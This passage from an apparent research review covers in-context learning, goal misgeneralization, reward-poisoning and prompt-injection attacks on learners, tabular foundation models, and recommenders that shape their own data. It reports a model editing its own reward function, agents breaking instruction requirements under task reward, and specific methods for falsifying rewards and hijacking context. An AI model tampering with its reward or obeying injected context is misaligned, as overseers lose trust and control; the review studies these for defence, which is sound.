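The transformer that fits a linear model is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search for weights that give a low loss. By that standard, a transformer that improves its estimate through several gradient steps is also an optimizer, and von Oswald and colleagues call it one. But the direction of improvement is built into its attention layers, and it never computes its total error or compares candidate estimates. Its objective, so far as it has one, is to fit a few numbers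 to the current sequence, which is very close to what outer training rewarded. It doesn't account for how a prediction might affect later inputs.

The Sokoban networks are the strongest candidates for learned search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues illustrated search inside a network with TreeQN, whose designers had built in a search through a tree of predicted situations. They speculated that a network without such a design would have to learn something similar to play chess well. The Sokoban networks did learn to plan without built-in search. However, intervening on their plans did not establish that the networks score complete plans against an explicit objective, as the definition requires, because local rules for extending and erasing paths might be enough to produce the plans.

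Whether the first two networks learn also depends on how learning is defined. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it broadly enough to include recognizing a familiar task.

Demski used weather prediction to show that the difference between modeling a task and learning is one of degree. If rain always lasts two days, a predictor only has to encode that rule. If a rainy day makes another one more likely, the predictor seems to learn from each example. If the patterns drift, so that rain sometimes comes in long spells and sometimes every other day, the best predictor starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. It is still only a good model of the weather and does not contain a second agent.

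### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A network can pursue a goal that its developers did not intend whether or not it searches. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure by behavior, as a case where the network is capable of the intended task in a new situation but competently does something else that would have been a good strategy in training. This definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. The paper treats mesa-optimization, which does require this, as a special case.

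One example is an agent that adapts in context. It had to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed every episode. Correct visits earned a reward and incorrect ones a penalty, and the agent received its past reward as an input. During training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

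The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still steered skillfully around obstacles, but it kept following the partner and collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. An agent that cared about reward should have started to explore after the first penalties. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability rather than a wrong goal.

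*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, reports that it even repeated an incorrect path after the demonstrator had gone. Its in-context learning therefore worked, since it picked up a new route during the episode and remembered it. The experiments do not show whether it remembered positions in space or the order of the spheres.

It is less certain that following was the agent's goal. Every partner in training was reliable, so an agent that followed one properly never practiced responding to penalties for following. An agent that valued following for its own sake would behave just like one that valued reward but had never learned to doubt a partner. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, which could fix the behavior in either case. The behavior meets Shah and colleagues' definition, but it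 doesn't show what the network represents internally.

The wrong goal can also come from the context. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, however, it responded "What's 6?", although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known. The ten examples fit the rules "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering" equally well.

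Running an agent for longer than in training may be enough to expose such a goal. In a grid world where agents collected apples and avoided monsters, shields were useful only while there were monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. When run for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. This failure does not depend on in-context learning, but operators would create a similar mismatch if they let a service's memory run far beyond the length of its training sequences.

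These cases don't show how common wrong goals are. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The partner-following agent is stronger evidence because *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that it showed the behavior without any coaxing.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why ordinary training lets such goals survive. It compares training for the highest average reward with training for the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. Suppose a wrong goal loses the agent one point in a single level out of 10,000 and nothing in the others. The average loss is 0.0001 points, which training may never remove, but the worst-case regret is a full point. The paper proves that wrong goals can survive approximate training for average reward but not approximate training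 for worst-case regret. In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels learned wrong goals. Existing methods that select levels by regret did better, though they did not always find the policy that the theorem requires.

Bad behavior is not evidence of a separate goal if the reward encouraged it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore separates goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralization. The case in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (November 2026) is mainly misspecification. Training agents on task reward alone made them violate the requirements in their instructions more often and in new ways. The reward covered the work accomplished but not those requirements, so the agents were doing what training rewarded. When training also covered compliance, the agents improved at both the work and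 compliance, and some of the violations went away. The safer behavior carried over to new tasks, including some in which the approval requirements changed partway through.

Lin and colleagues tried to prevent such problems by rewarding their language models only for completed games, which leaves fewer loopholes in the reward for a model to exploit. This approach would not have helped with the partner-following agent, because its reward was already correct.

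### Whether the target is whatever predicted reward

According to one argument, an inner learner's target can be predicted from its training. Outer training keeps procedures that raise total reward, and a procedure can improve during a task only by using an input that carries information about reward. The inner learner should therefore end up pursuing whatever signal predicted reward in training. In Wang and colleagues' bandit tasks, that signal could only be the reward input.

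The argument does not settle the question when several signals predict reward equally well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Both features predicted the reward perfectly. They then tested which object 108 agents reached first when given a choice of two, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did.

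The agents' preferences were also fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Agents retrained on a second object still valued features of the first, even if the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and valued the second object's new features less. So the agents' targets depended on which features stood out and what the agents had learned earlier, as well as on what currently predicted reward. These agents were convolutional networks that did not learn in context, so the same pattern may not hold for an agent that adapts during a task.

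A training environment can contain enough information to tell two goals apart without determining which one an agent learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, so its timing shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light will both keep pressing, and training distinguishes between agents only by their behavior.

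The partner-following agent is a more direct counterexample, since its past reward was one of its inputs and it ignored the penalties. The argument can be partly repaired by considering how much a signal helps the agent choose, given the other signals it has. While the partner was present and always right, its path was enough to determine where the agent should go next, so past rewards added nothing. How hard a signal is to use may also matter. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a stable proxy saves a network work, because training has already established that the proxy leads to reward. Following a partner is much easier than working out an order from scattered rewards.

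Even the repaired argument fails to distinguish using a reward signal from wanting more reward. In the bandits with linked arms, a loss could be as useful as a win, and the eleventh arm's small payout was useful mainly as information. Rewards in these tasks were evidence about what to do, and the networks' choices don't show whether a network also represents reward as something to maximize.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that seek reward, because the reward's role is to shape the weights. A note added in 2023 restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment. In-context learners complicate this view because they may be trained with such a method and also receive the reward as an input. The trained network could then run an inner algorithm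 that maximizes the reward it observes, though the outer algorithm does not guarantee this.

Language models can pursue a displayed reward without any such training. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), models with frozen weights saw their reward after each attempt and, if it was too low, were told to reflect on how to improve. Some exploited the scoring, and in the most extreme cases GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, edited its own reward function. This shows that reflection in context can uncover strategies that a single attempt would not. The result is weak evidence that training instilled a goal, because the models were following an instruction to raise their reward.

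According to Hubinger and colleagues, outer training can build information about the training objective into a network's weights, or the network can infer it from its inputs as it runs. In the partner-following agent, outer training seems to have built the habit of following into the weights, while the inputs supplied the route. If the inputs supply the target itself, anyone who controls them can redirect the network without changing its weights.

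## Tests with falsified rewards and hostile context

An opponent can corrupt what an in-context learner learns by falsifying some of its inputs, whereas corrupting what an ordinary network has learned requires tampering with its training data or weights. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) note that earlier work on reward poisoning mostly dealt with rewards falsified during training. The agents in that work typically did not use rewards at run time, so falsifying rewards after training would not have affected them.

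They tested the new kind of attack on bandits with five arms and 500 pulls. Each arm's average payoff lay between 0 and 1. At each pull, an attacker had a 40% chance of being able to change the reward the agent saw, but regret was still calculated from the true rewards. The simplest attacker chose one number for each arm and added it to that arm's reward at every opportunity. A penalty was meant to keep the square root of the sum of these numbers' squares below 3.

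That budget is enough to reverse the apparent order of the arms. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.9 and the worst 0.1. The attacker subtracts 2 from the first and adds 2 to the second, which uses 2.83 of the budget. Only 40% of rewards change, so each average shifts by 0.8, and the best arm now appears to average 0.1 and the worst 0.9. A learner that chooses the arm with the highest average observed reward will settle on the worst arm.

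The researchers started from a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict an expert's choice from records of a task, then trained it adversarially on 200 bandits at once, each with its own attacker. In every round, the attackers learned to lower the transformer's true reward, and the transformer learned to identify the best arm from the falsified records. The final tests used attackers from separate training runs. The last column of the table gives each method's regret against attackers trained on that method.

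| Method | No attack | Random falsification | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Thompson sampling, robust version | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| UCB, robust version | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| The same with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167, so even the badly misled methods did better than not learning at all. Robust versions of the standard algorithms, designed for corrupted rewards and tuned for this test, helped very little. Adversarial training cut the transformer's regret under attack by more than half and only slightly worsened its performance on clean data.

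### A posterior that allows for lying

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the trained transformer still behaves like Thompson sampling, but with a posterior corrected for the attack. Write $\psi(\tau)$ for the probability of task $\tau$ in training, $p_\tau$ for its honest rewards, $q_\tau$ for the rewards its attacker produces, and $\varepsilon$ for the chance of falsification. The corrected posterior after a record $D$ of actions $a_h$ and rewards $r_h$ is then

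$$p(\tau \mid D) \propto \psi(\tau) \prod_h \left[(1-\varepsilon)\, p_\tau(r_h \mid a_h) + \varepsilon\, q_\tau(r_h \mid a_h)\right].$$

An ordinary Bayesian learner in effect sets $\varepsilon$ to zero. In the example above, the best arm's rewards cluster around 0.9 and −1.1. Without falsification, no arm pays −1.1 on average, so a learner with the corrected posterior can discount the second cluster and recover the true payoff. The researchers have not proved that training reaches this solution, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

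If this reading is right, small falsifications should be harder to handle than large ones, because they look like true rewards. Consistent with this, when the researchers trained and tested with a budget of 1 instead of 3, the adversarially trained network had a regret of 29.3, within the margin of error of the plain transformer's 31.6 and Thompson sampling's 30.1. The same network, trained only on the small budget, had a regret of 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3 and 34.9 against those with a budget of 5, so its robustness carried over to larger falsifications.

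In the random falsification column, the adversarially trained transformer did worse than it did against attackers trained to hurt its performance, and no better than the other methods. A likely reason is that $q_\tau$ depends on the task. A trained attacker tends to push down the best arm's rewards, so implausibly low rewards help identify that arm, whereas random falsification provides no such clue. In a second kind of bandit, where the payoffs of ten arms all depended on the same two hidden numbers, the transformer's regret was 2.5 under attack and 3.9 without one, although the margins of error overlap. Other methods had a regret of 35 or more under attack. A defence that relies partly on recognizing how an attacker behaves could fail against one that behaves differently.

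### Attackers that watch the learner

Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which were transformers that received the agent's past choices and true rewards and could adjust what they falsified during the episode. The table shows regret in this longer set of runs, again with 40% of rewards open to falsification.

| Attacks used in the transformer's training | No attack | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
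|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Non-adaptive | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Adaptive | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training on non-adaptive attacks gave almost no protection against adaptive ones. Training on adaptive attacks did protect against them, but regret on clean data rose to 21.3, and regret against the simpler attackers was two-thirds higher than for the transformer trained on those attackers. Results with adaptive attackers varied a lot between runs, with 95% intervals of about 88.1 ± 20, 37.1 ± 7 and 21.3 ± 9. The benefit under attack is therefore clear, but the increase in regret on clean data is uncertain.

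An adaptive attacker also needs access to fewer rewards to do similar damage. When it could falsify only 10% of rewards, it raised Thompson sampling's regret to about 91, close to what a non-adaptive attacker achieved with 40%. An operator who knows what share of the rewards might be false therefore can't tell from that alone how much damage to expect.

Like the original method, this one requires someone to supply the best action for every training task. When the researchers replaced a random 30% of those answers with the second-best arm, regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack. They suggest training on stored records with simulated attacks, which would remove the need for live practice environments but would still require good answers.

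The approach also worked beyond bandit problems. In a small grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, the adversarially trained transformer earned 242 points under attack and the plain one earned 144. Without an attack, the plain transformer scored higher, with 307 points to 267.

### One false example in forty

Regression shows more directly why a learner can be so easy to mislead. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, attacked the single layer of linear attention that learns to take one gradient step. Its prediction for a query $x_q$ after $M$ examples has the form

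$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^\top W x_q,$$

where $W$ is a matrix fixed in training. Each example adds its own term to the sum, and nothing limits the size of a term. They proved that an attacker who replaces any single example can therefore produce any prediction at all.

If four examples each have input 1 and answer 2, the query is 1, and $W = 1$, then the prediction is 2. The attacker can raise it to 10 by changing one answer from 2 to 34, since (2 + 2 + 2 + 34) / 4 = 10. Changing that example's input from 1 to 17 instead has the same effect. So a filter that checks only the answers, or only the inputs, for unusual values would miss one of the two attacks.

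Ordinary eight-layer transformers given 40 examples were vulnerable too. An attacker could usually bring the output close to a chosen target by altering one example's input, but generally had to change several examples when altering the answers instead. Adversarial training helped, and gave some protection against larger attacks. Networks trained against three altered examples resisted seven much better than before. Adding adversarial training at the end of ordinary training worked about as well as using it from the start.

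A longer context protected the network when the attacker could change only a fixed number of examples, but it made almost no difference when the attacker could change a fixed proportion of them.

Anwar and colleagues then tried each attack on other networks. Attacks transferred well between small transformers but poorly between large ones, even when two networks differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks designed for gradient descent or least squares also failed to make ordinary transformers give the attacker's chosen answer. This adds to the evidence that such transformers don't simply run either algorithm, at least on unusual inputs. Poor transfer also means that a retrained network may resist old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

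### Robust rules for new classification tasks

An attacker may be able to alter only the case the network has to judge, not the examples it learns from, as when a fraudster disguises a payment. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that adversarial training can prepare a network for such attacks on tasks it has never seen. The network receives unaltered examples of two classes, then a query that an attacker has shifted by up to a fixed distance. With enough layers, its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve under attack, which ordinary training does not accomplish even with unlimited data.

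The difference is in how much weight the classifier gives each feature. Let $\mu$ hold the average of each feature for one class (the other class has averages $-\mu$), and let $\Sigma$ hold the features' variances and covariances. The best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ without an attacker and $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$ with one, where $\tau$ grows with the distance the attacker can shift the query.

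Suppose one feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The ordinary rule gives them weights of 1 and 10, because the second feature varies so little. It classifies 92% of honest queries correctly. An attacker who can shift the query by 0.51 cuts that to about 1%, mostly by changing the second feature. The robust rule for this attacker has $\tau = 1$ and weights of about 0.5 and 0.1. It classifies 85% of queries correctly when they are honest and 69% under attack. Even the best possible defence here loses accuracy on honest queries, so more training would not remove the loss. Kumano also shows that the robust rule can take more examples to learn.

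*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well linear attention and a one-layer version of Mamba ignore false examples. Mamba is a recurrent design whose gates control how much each input counts. Some training examples contained an extra pattern and had random labels, so a network could learn to discount any example with that pattern. Both designs could then handle new tasks, but linear attention failed once half of the examples were corrupt. Mamba's gates could filter out a larger share if training had included enough corrupt examples.

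The guarantee covers new corrupting patterns only if they contain a suitable blend of the ones in training. Like the transformers of Sasnauskas and colleagues, these networks learn to recognize the kinds of corruption they were trained on, and an opponent can look for a kind that was not in training.

### Does fast learning make a model easy to mislead?

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms behind rapid in-context learning are plausibly the same ones that make language models susceptible to context poisoning and prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the model reads. They did not test this conjecture.

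The two coins from earlier, which land on "1" with probability 0.9 and 0.1, illustrate their argument. Suppose an opponent inserts two false zeros after ten ones. The learner that assumes a fixed coin still gives the next "1" a probability of 0.90. The learner that assumes the coin switches one time in ten lowers its probability from 0.81 to 0.24, because two zeros are good evidence of a switch. The same calculation lets it recover quickly from real changes and makes it vulnerable to false ones.

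Regression has a similar trade-off. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derived a limit on the loss of a linear transformer when an opponent shifts the distribution of tasks. The effect of the shift is smaller when the network relies more on what it learned in training and less on its context. In the simplest case, where every input is 1, the estimate after $N$ examples is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{N + \lambda},$$

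and a larger $\lambda$ means more reliance on training. With four honest examples of $y = 1$, the estimate is 0.94 for $\lambda = 0.25$ and 0.5 for $\lambda = 4$. Raising one of the four answers by 1 moves the first estimate by 0.24 and the second by 0.13. The second learner is about half as easy to mislead, and it has also learned about half as much from honest data.

The trade-off is strict only when a learner can't distinguish false data from clean data. In the main bandit test, adversarial training greatly reduced the harm from large falsifications and barely slowed learning on clean data. It had no clear benefit when the falsifications were small.

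For language models, the evidence is indirect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt as evidence that shifts a model's belief in hidden concepts, and predicts the sudden changes in behavior that appear as examples accumulate. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the effect of harmful examples follows a power law in their number, as one might expect if models learn from them as they do from harmless ones. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule to describe how models weigh helpful and inappropriate material in the same context. These findings are compatible with a shared mechanism, but a model could also follow a hidden instruction because it was trained to follow instructions, while learning very little from the context.

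The results show no consistent link between a model's capability and how easily it is hijacked, although one would expect more capable models to be easier to hijack if fast learning were the main cause. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes earlier tests of GPT-3-era models, in which larger models were generally more vulnerable, with at least one exception. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, found that attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of only 8.4%, but its success at its actual tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an attack can do damage without taking control. Capability is also only a rough measure of learning speed. A proper test would measure learning speed and vulnerability to injection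 in the same models, or disable the parts that support in-context learning and see whether injection still works.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger or deeper models better resist misleading context. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, asked GPT-2 models to name the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport after repeating the true statement that he is not good at basketball. The 12-layer model answered "basketball" after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after eleven. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that wider linear transformers tolerated larger shifts. But Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more layers when an attacker optimized the false examples against each network. A model's resistance to untailored misleading context is weak evidence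 that it would resist an attack designed for it.

In-context learning can also serve as a defence, with limited success so far. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adding examples of attacks and correct responses to the prompt of Google's Gemini. The examples worked much better at the end of the conversation than at the start, and adding more of them had no strong effect. A learner that simply added up evidence would improve with more examples, wherever they were placed.

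### Services that face opponents

A fraud ring that controls some accounts could file false reports with a filter that learns from recent payments, like the one described earlier. If the ring supplies 5% of the records, extending the history from 1,000 records to 10,000 raises the number of false ones from 50 to 500, and the regression results suggest that the filter would be no safer. Capping how many records each party can contribute would help more, as long as the operator can tell which accounts the same party controls.

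Adversarial training is realistic for such a filter because banks eventually learn the truth about many payments and can train the filter on it as the correct answer. It is harder for a service that ranks news or recommends products, because nobody knows for certain what the best choice would have been. In either case, the operator has to decide which attacks to train on. The bandit results support including both small falsifications that look honest and attackers that respond to the filter's behavior. They also support training new attackers against each new version of the filter.

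This defence probably also makes the service rely more on in-context learning. Each combination of a task and an attacker is effectively another hidden task, and the network has to work out from its recent inputs what is true and which sources might be lying. In the experiments with digits and regression, a greater variety of tasks favoured in-context learning over recall, so training against many adaptive attackers should do the same, though nobody has measured whether adversarial training strengthens in-context learning in general. If it does, hardening a filter this way would make its behaviour depend even more on its recent history.

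## AI services that learn from data they also influence

If training against attackers makes a fraud filter depend more on its recent history, its operator can no longer treat an approved version as a finished product. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its account of advanced AI on such products. In Drexler's account, developing new AI services is itself a service, so no single agent has to learn everything or rewrite itself. A development process with plenty of data and computing power would build, test and release each system, and the released version could be "a fixed, stable software object".

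Drexler argues that AI systems don't have to learn while in use, whereas people can't easily separate doing a job from learning on it. His main example is self-driving cars. The manufacturer pools the experience of the whole fleet, trains a better version, tests it and sends it to every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times faster than one. If the manufacturer promptly corrects each new kind of error, the chance that any particular car ever encounters that error is at most about one in a thousand.

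In principle, an in-context learner fits this arrangement because its weights stay the same between releases. But an error that arises from one copy's history may never occur in another copy or in the developers' laboratory, so central correction works less well for such errors. Drexler also says that trained reinforcement learning agents use their skills without receiving any reward. That is true of most such agents, but not of Wang and colleagues' bandit network, which needed the reward as an input.

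Developers can separate learning from use, as Drexler says, but freezing the weights may not be enough to do it. He also describes adaptive agents and warns that services could build comfortable filter bubbles for people who welcome them, and that several services working together could develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended.

### Four conditions to check

The three conditions that Wang and colleagues combined, along with training on whole sequences, give four questions to ask about any service:

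- Does it have a memory that spans several inputs?
- Did its training data mix many hidden tasks, too many to memorize easily?
- Does its input show how earlier cases turned out?
- Did training score it on whole sequences, so that it gained from using early inputs to handle later ones?

The last question is easy to overlook. If developers split up their records and shuffle them before training, the network isn't trained to use a history, even if the operators give it one later. The table applies the questions to four kinds of service.

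| Service | Memory | Many hidden tasks | Outcomes in the input | Whole sequences in training | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees one message at a time | No | Probably | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Recommender that reads user histories | Yes | Yes, one or more per user | Yes, clicks and purchases | Often | Plausible |
| Tabular predictor such as TabPFN | Yes, a table of past cases | Yes, by design | Yes, the known answers | Yes | Documented |
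| Language-model agent with stored memory | Yes | Yes | Often, as errors, test results or corrections | Yes for the model, often not for the memory | Documented in experiments |

If all four answers are yes, the service is worth testing, but it may still not learn. Learning also depends on the architecture, and the ability to learn can fade if training continues.

A service that doesn't meet the conditions for a learning algorithm to emerge inside its network may meet them later. The developers of a spam filter that sees one message at a time might raise its accuracy by also showing it the sender's last 50 messages and users' verdicts on them. If they built the filter on a language model, the model has already trained on long sequences from many sources, so adding a few dozen recent verdicts to the prompt would meet the remaining conditions, even though the operator might see it as a minor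 upgrade.

### Predictors that learn each new table

Tabular predictors are the clearest case because their developers deliberately train them to learn in context. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called TabPFN on about 100 million artificial tables. They generated each table from a random causal model, a network of variables in which some determine others through random functions plus noise. They gave TabPFN some rows of each table with their answers and trained it to predict the answers for the rest.

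TabPFN reads all the known cases in a real table, such as past patients with their diagnoses, and predicts the new ones in a single pass, with no change to its weights. On classification tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest other methods did after four hours of tuning. Hollmann and colleagues describe their approach as programming by example. They generated tables with missing values so that training would produce an algorithm that handles them.

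These predictors are now commercial products. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that handles a million rows and still trains only on artificial data. Google has built a similar model, TabFM, into its data-analysis service, BigQuery, where customers can run it with a simple database query (Kong and Das, 2026). *Introducing TabFM*, which announced the model, lists customer churn and financial fraud as typical prediction problems for tabular data. A company can therefore use an in-context learner on its customer records without training a model.

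TabPFN is designed to ignore the order of the rows. That suits a table of molecules, but in a table of payments from January to June, the January rows count as much as the June ones unless the table has a column for the date. The standard models also encounter little change during training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that the known and new cases in each artificial training table come from the same process, so the models can fail silently when real data drift away from the known cases.

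Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, tried to fix this by changing the training tasks. They generated artificial tables with dated rows, in which some links in the causal model grew stronger or weaker over time, and a second random model determined how. After training on about 30 million such tables, the network could extrapolate. In one test, it was given two moving clusters of points at dates 0 to 3 and had to classify points at dates 4 to 6. It moved the boundary onward and made less certain predictions for later dates, while the ordinary TabPFN mostly kept its old boundary.

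On eight artificial test sets, the new network's accuracy after the shift was 0.754, compared with 0.665 for the best other method. On ten real data sets, the figures were 0.736 and 0.712. A second measure, of how well the predictions separate the classes, was almost the same for both on the real data, at 0.822 and 0.820. On real data that had not shifted, the new network's accuracy was 0.814 and the ordinary TabPFN's was 0.822, a difference within the margins of error.

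The gain was much larger on artificial data than on real data. Helli and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger shifts in the artificial datasets and partly to the complexity of the real ones. They also found that their encoding of dates contributed little, so most of the improvement came from the training tasks, as the theory predicts.

Nguyen and colleagues later tested the drift-resilient network on 14 data sets with other kinds of shift, such as photographs in a different style. Every shift that harmed the ordinary TabPFN also harmed the new network, which did measurably worse on three of the data sets. Helli and colleagues had not designed it for such shifts, but operators usually can't know in advance which kind of shift they will face.

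*Beyond IID* (2026), written partly by TabPFN's makers, compared 11 methods on 142 data sets. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, tabular foundation models were competitive when the test cases came later than the known cases. They fell behind older methods on larger tables and when the test cases came from groups absent from the known cases, such as a new hospital. Table size may no longer be an obstacle, since Grinsztajn and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 beats heavily tuned tree-based methods on tables of up to a million rows.

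The service itself can cause some of the drift. Helli and colleagues note that fraudsters adapt their strategies to the models that detect them. A bank that blocks the payments its predictor flags may also never find out which of them were honest, and this can distort its table of known cases. If the bank refreshes that table every night, the predictor learns from data it has already filtered. Ordinary models have the same problem when developers retrain them, but here it arises without retraining.

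### Recommenders and agents that read their own history

Many recommenders now work like language models. They read the sequence of things a person has clicked, watched or bought and predict the next one. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta, describes a system of this kind that has 1.5 trillion parameters and serves a platform with billions of users.

Such a recommender responds to its recent inputs, since two people with different histories get different suggestions. It is less clear whether it learns anything new about a person or only matches them to a type of customer already seen in training. An operator could test this by inventing a customer whose tastes match nobody's, such as one who clicks only on titles that begin with M, and checking whether the predictions improve as that customer's history grows.

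Even a recommender that only recognizes types can draw wrong conclusions from data it has influenced. Suppose a reader would click on half of all sports stories and half of all politics stories. If the service shows nine sports stories for every politics story, ten stories will bring 4.5 sports clicks and 0.5 politics clicks on average. A predictor given only the clicks will infer a nine-to-one preference for sports. If the service fills the next page in that proportion, the imbalance will persist, although the reader likes both subjects equally. A history that also included the stories the reader ignored would show that the reader clicks on about half of the stories in each subject.

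Jiang et al. and Lin et al. documented language-model agents improving over several attempts at a task. Agents that keep notes for weeks are harder to classify. Run and Ding include an agent in their field only if what it retains changes its later decisions in an environment it encounters repeatedly. A chatbot that remembers a user's name doesn't qualify, but a coding agent does if it notes that a certain test fails on Mondays and plans around that the next week.

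Run and Ding stress that the frozen model is only one part of such an agent. Other software decides which records to store, shorten and retrieve. The agent adapts through this software, which is also a common source of failure. An operator who changes how the agent searches its records therefore changes how it learns, even though the model stays the same. The agent also writes many of these records itself, so its mistakes can become evidence for its later decisions.

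### Short-sighted learners that change their own data

A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its readers better or by making them easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted, but they were concerned about learners that use it as an unintended way to score better.

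Many learners don't learn to do this, because their training is based only on the current prediction or reward. Krueger and colleagues examined what happens when developers add an outer loop to such training. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, including their weights.

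They designed two small tests. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes 1 from the next.

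The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more now but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The training method counted only the current reward, so the agent should always defect. Cooperation is a failure because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation.

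Standard short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent. Krueger and colleagues identified two causes. First, an outer loop that scores learners over several rounds can favor those that invest in the future. Second, failures also occurred when the copying took place after every round, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a better reward when the outer loop chooses which agents to copy.

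The second cause can operate without any outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Because it tends to repeat its moves, it mostly compares cooperating after cooperating, which is worth 0, with defecting after defecting, which is worth −0.5. These failures required a specially chosen starting situation, without which Q-learning always learned to defect. Still, designing a learner to ignore the future may not ensure that it does.

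To remedy this, the researchers rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefited from each investment. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most cases, but cooperation remained as high as 20% in a population of ten with copying after every round.

They then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each time the recommender showed a reader an article at the top of the page, readers of that type became more interested in similar articles. Readers also became more likely to return if they liked the top article. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks, and the outer loop copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps.

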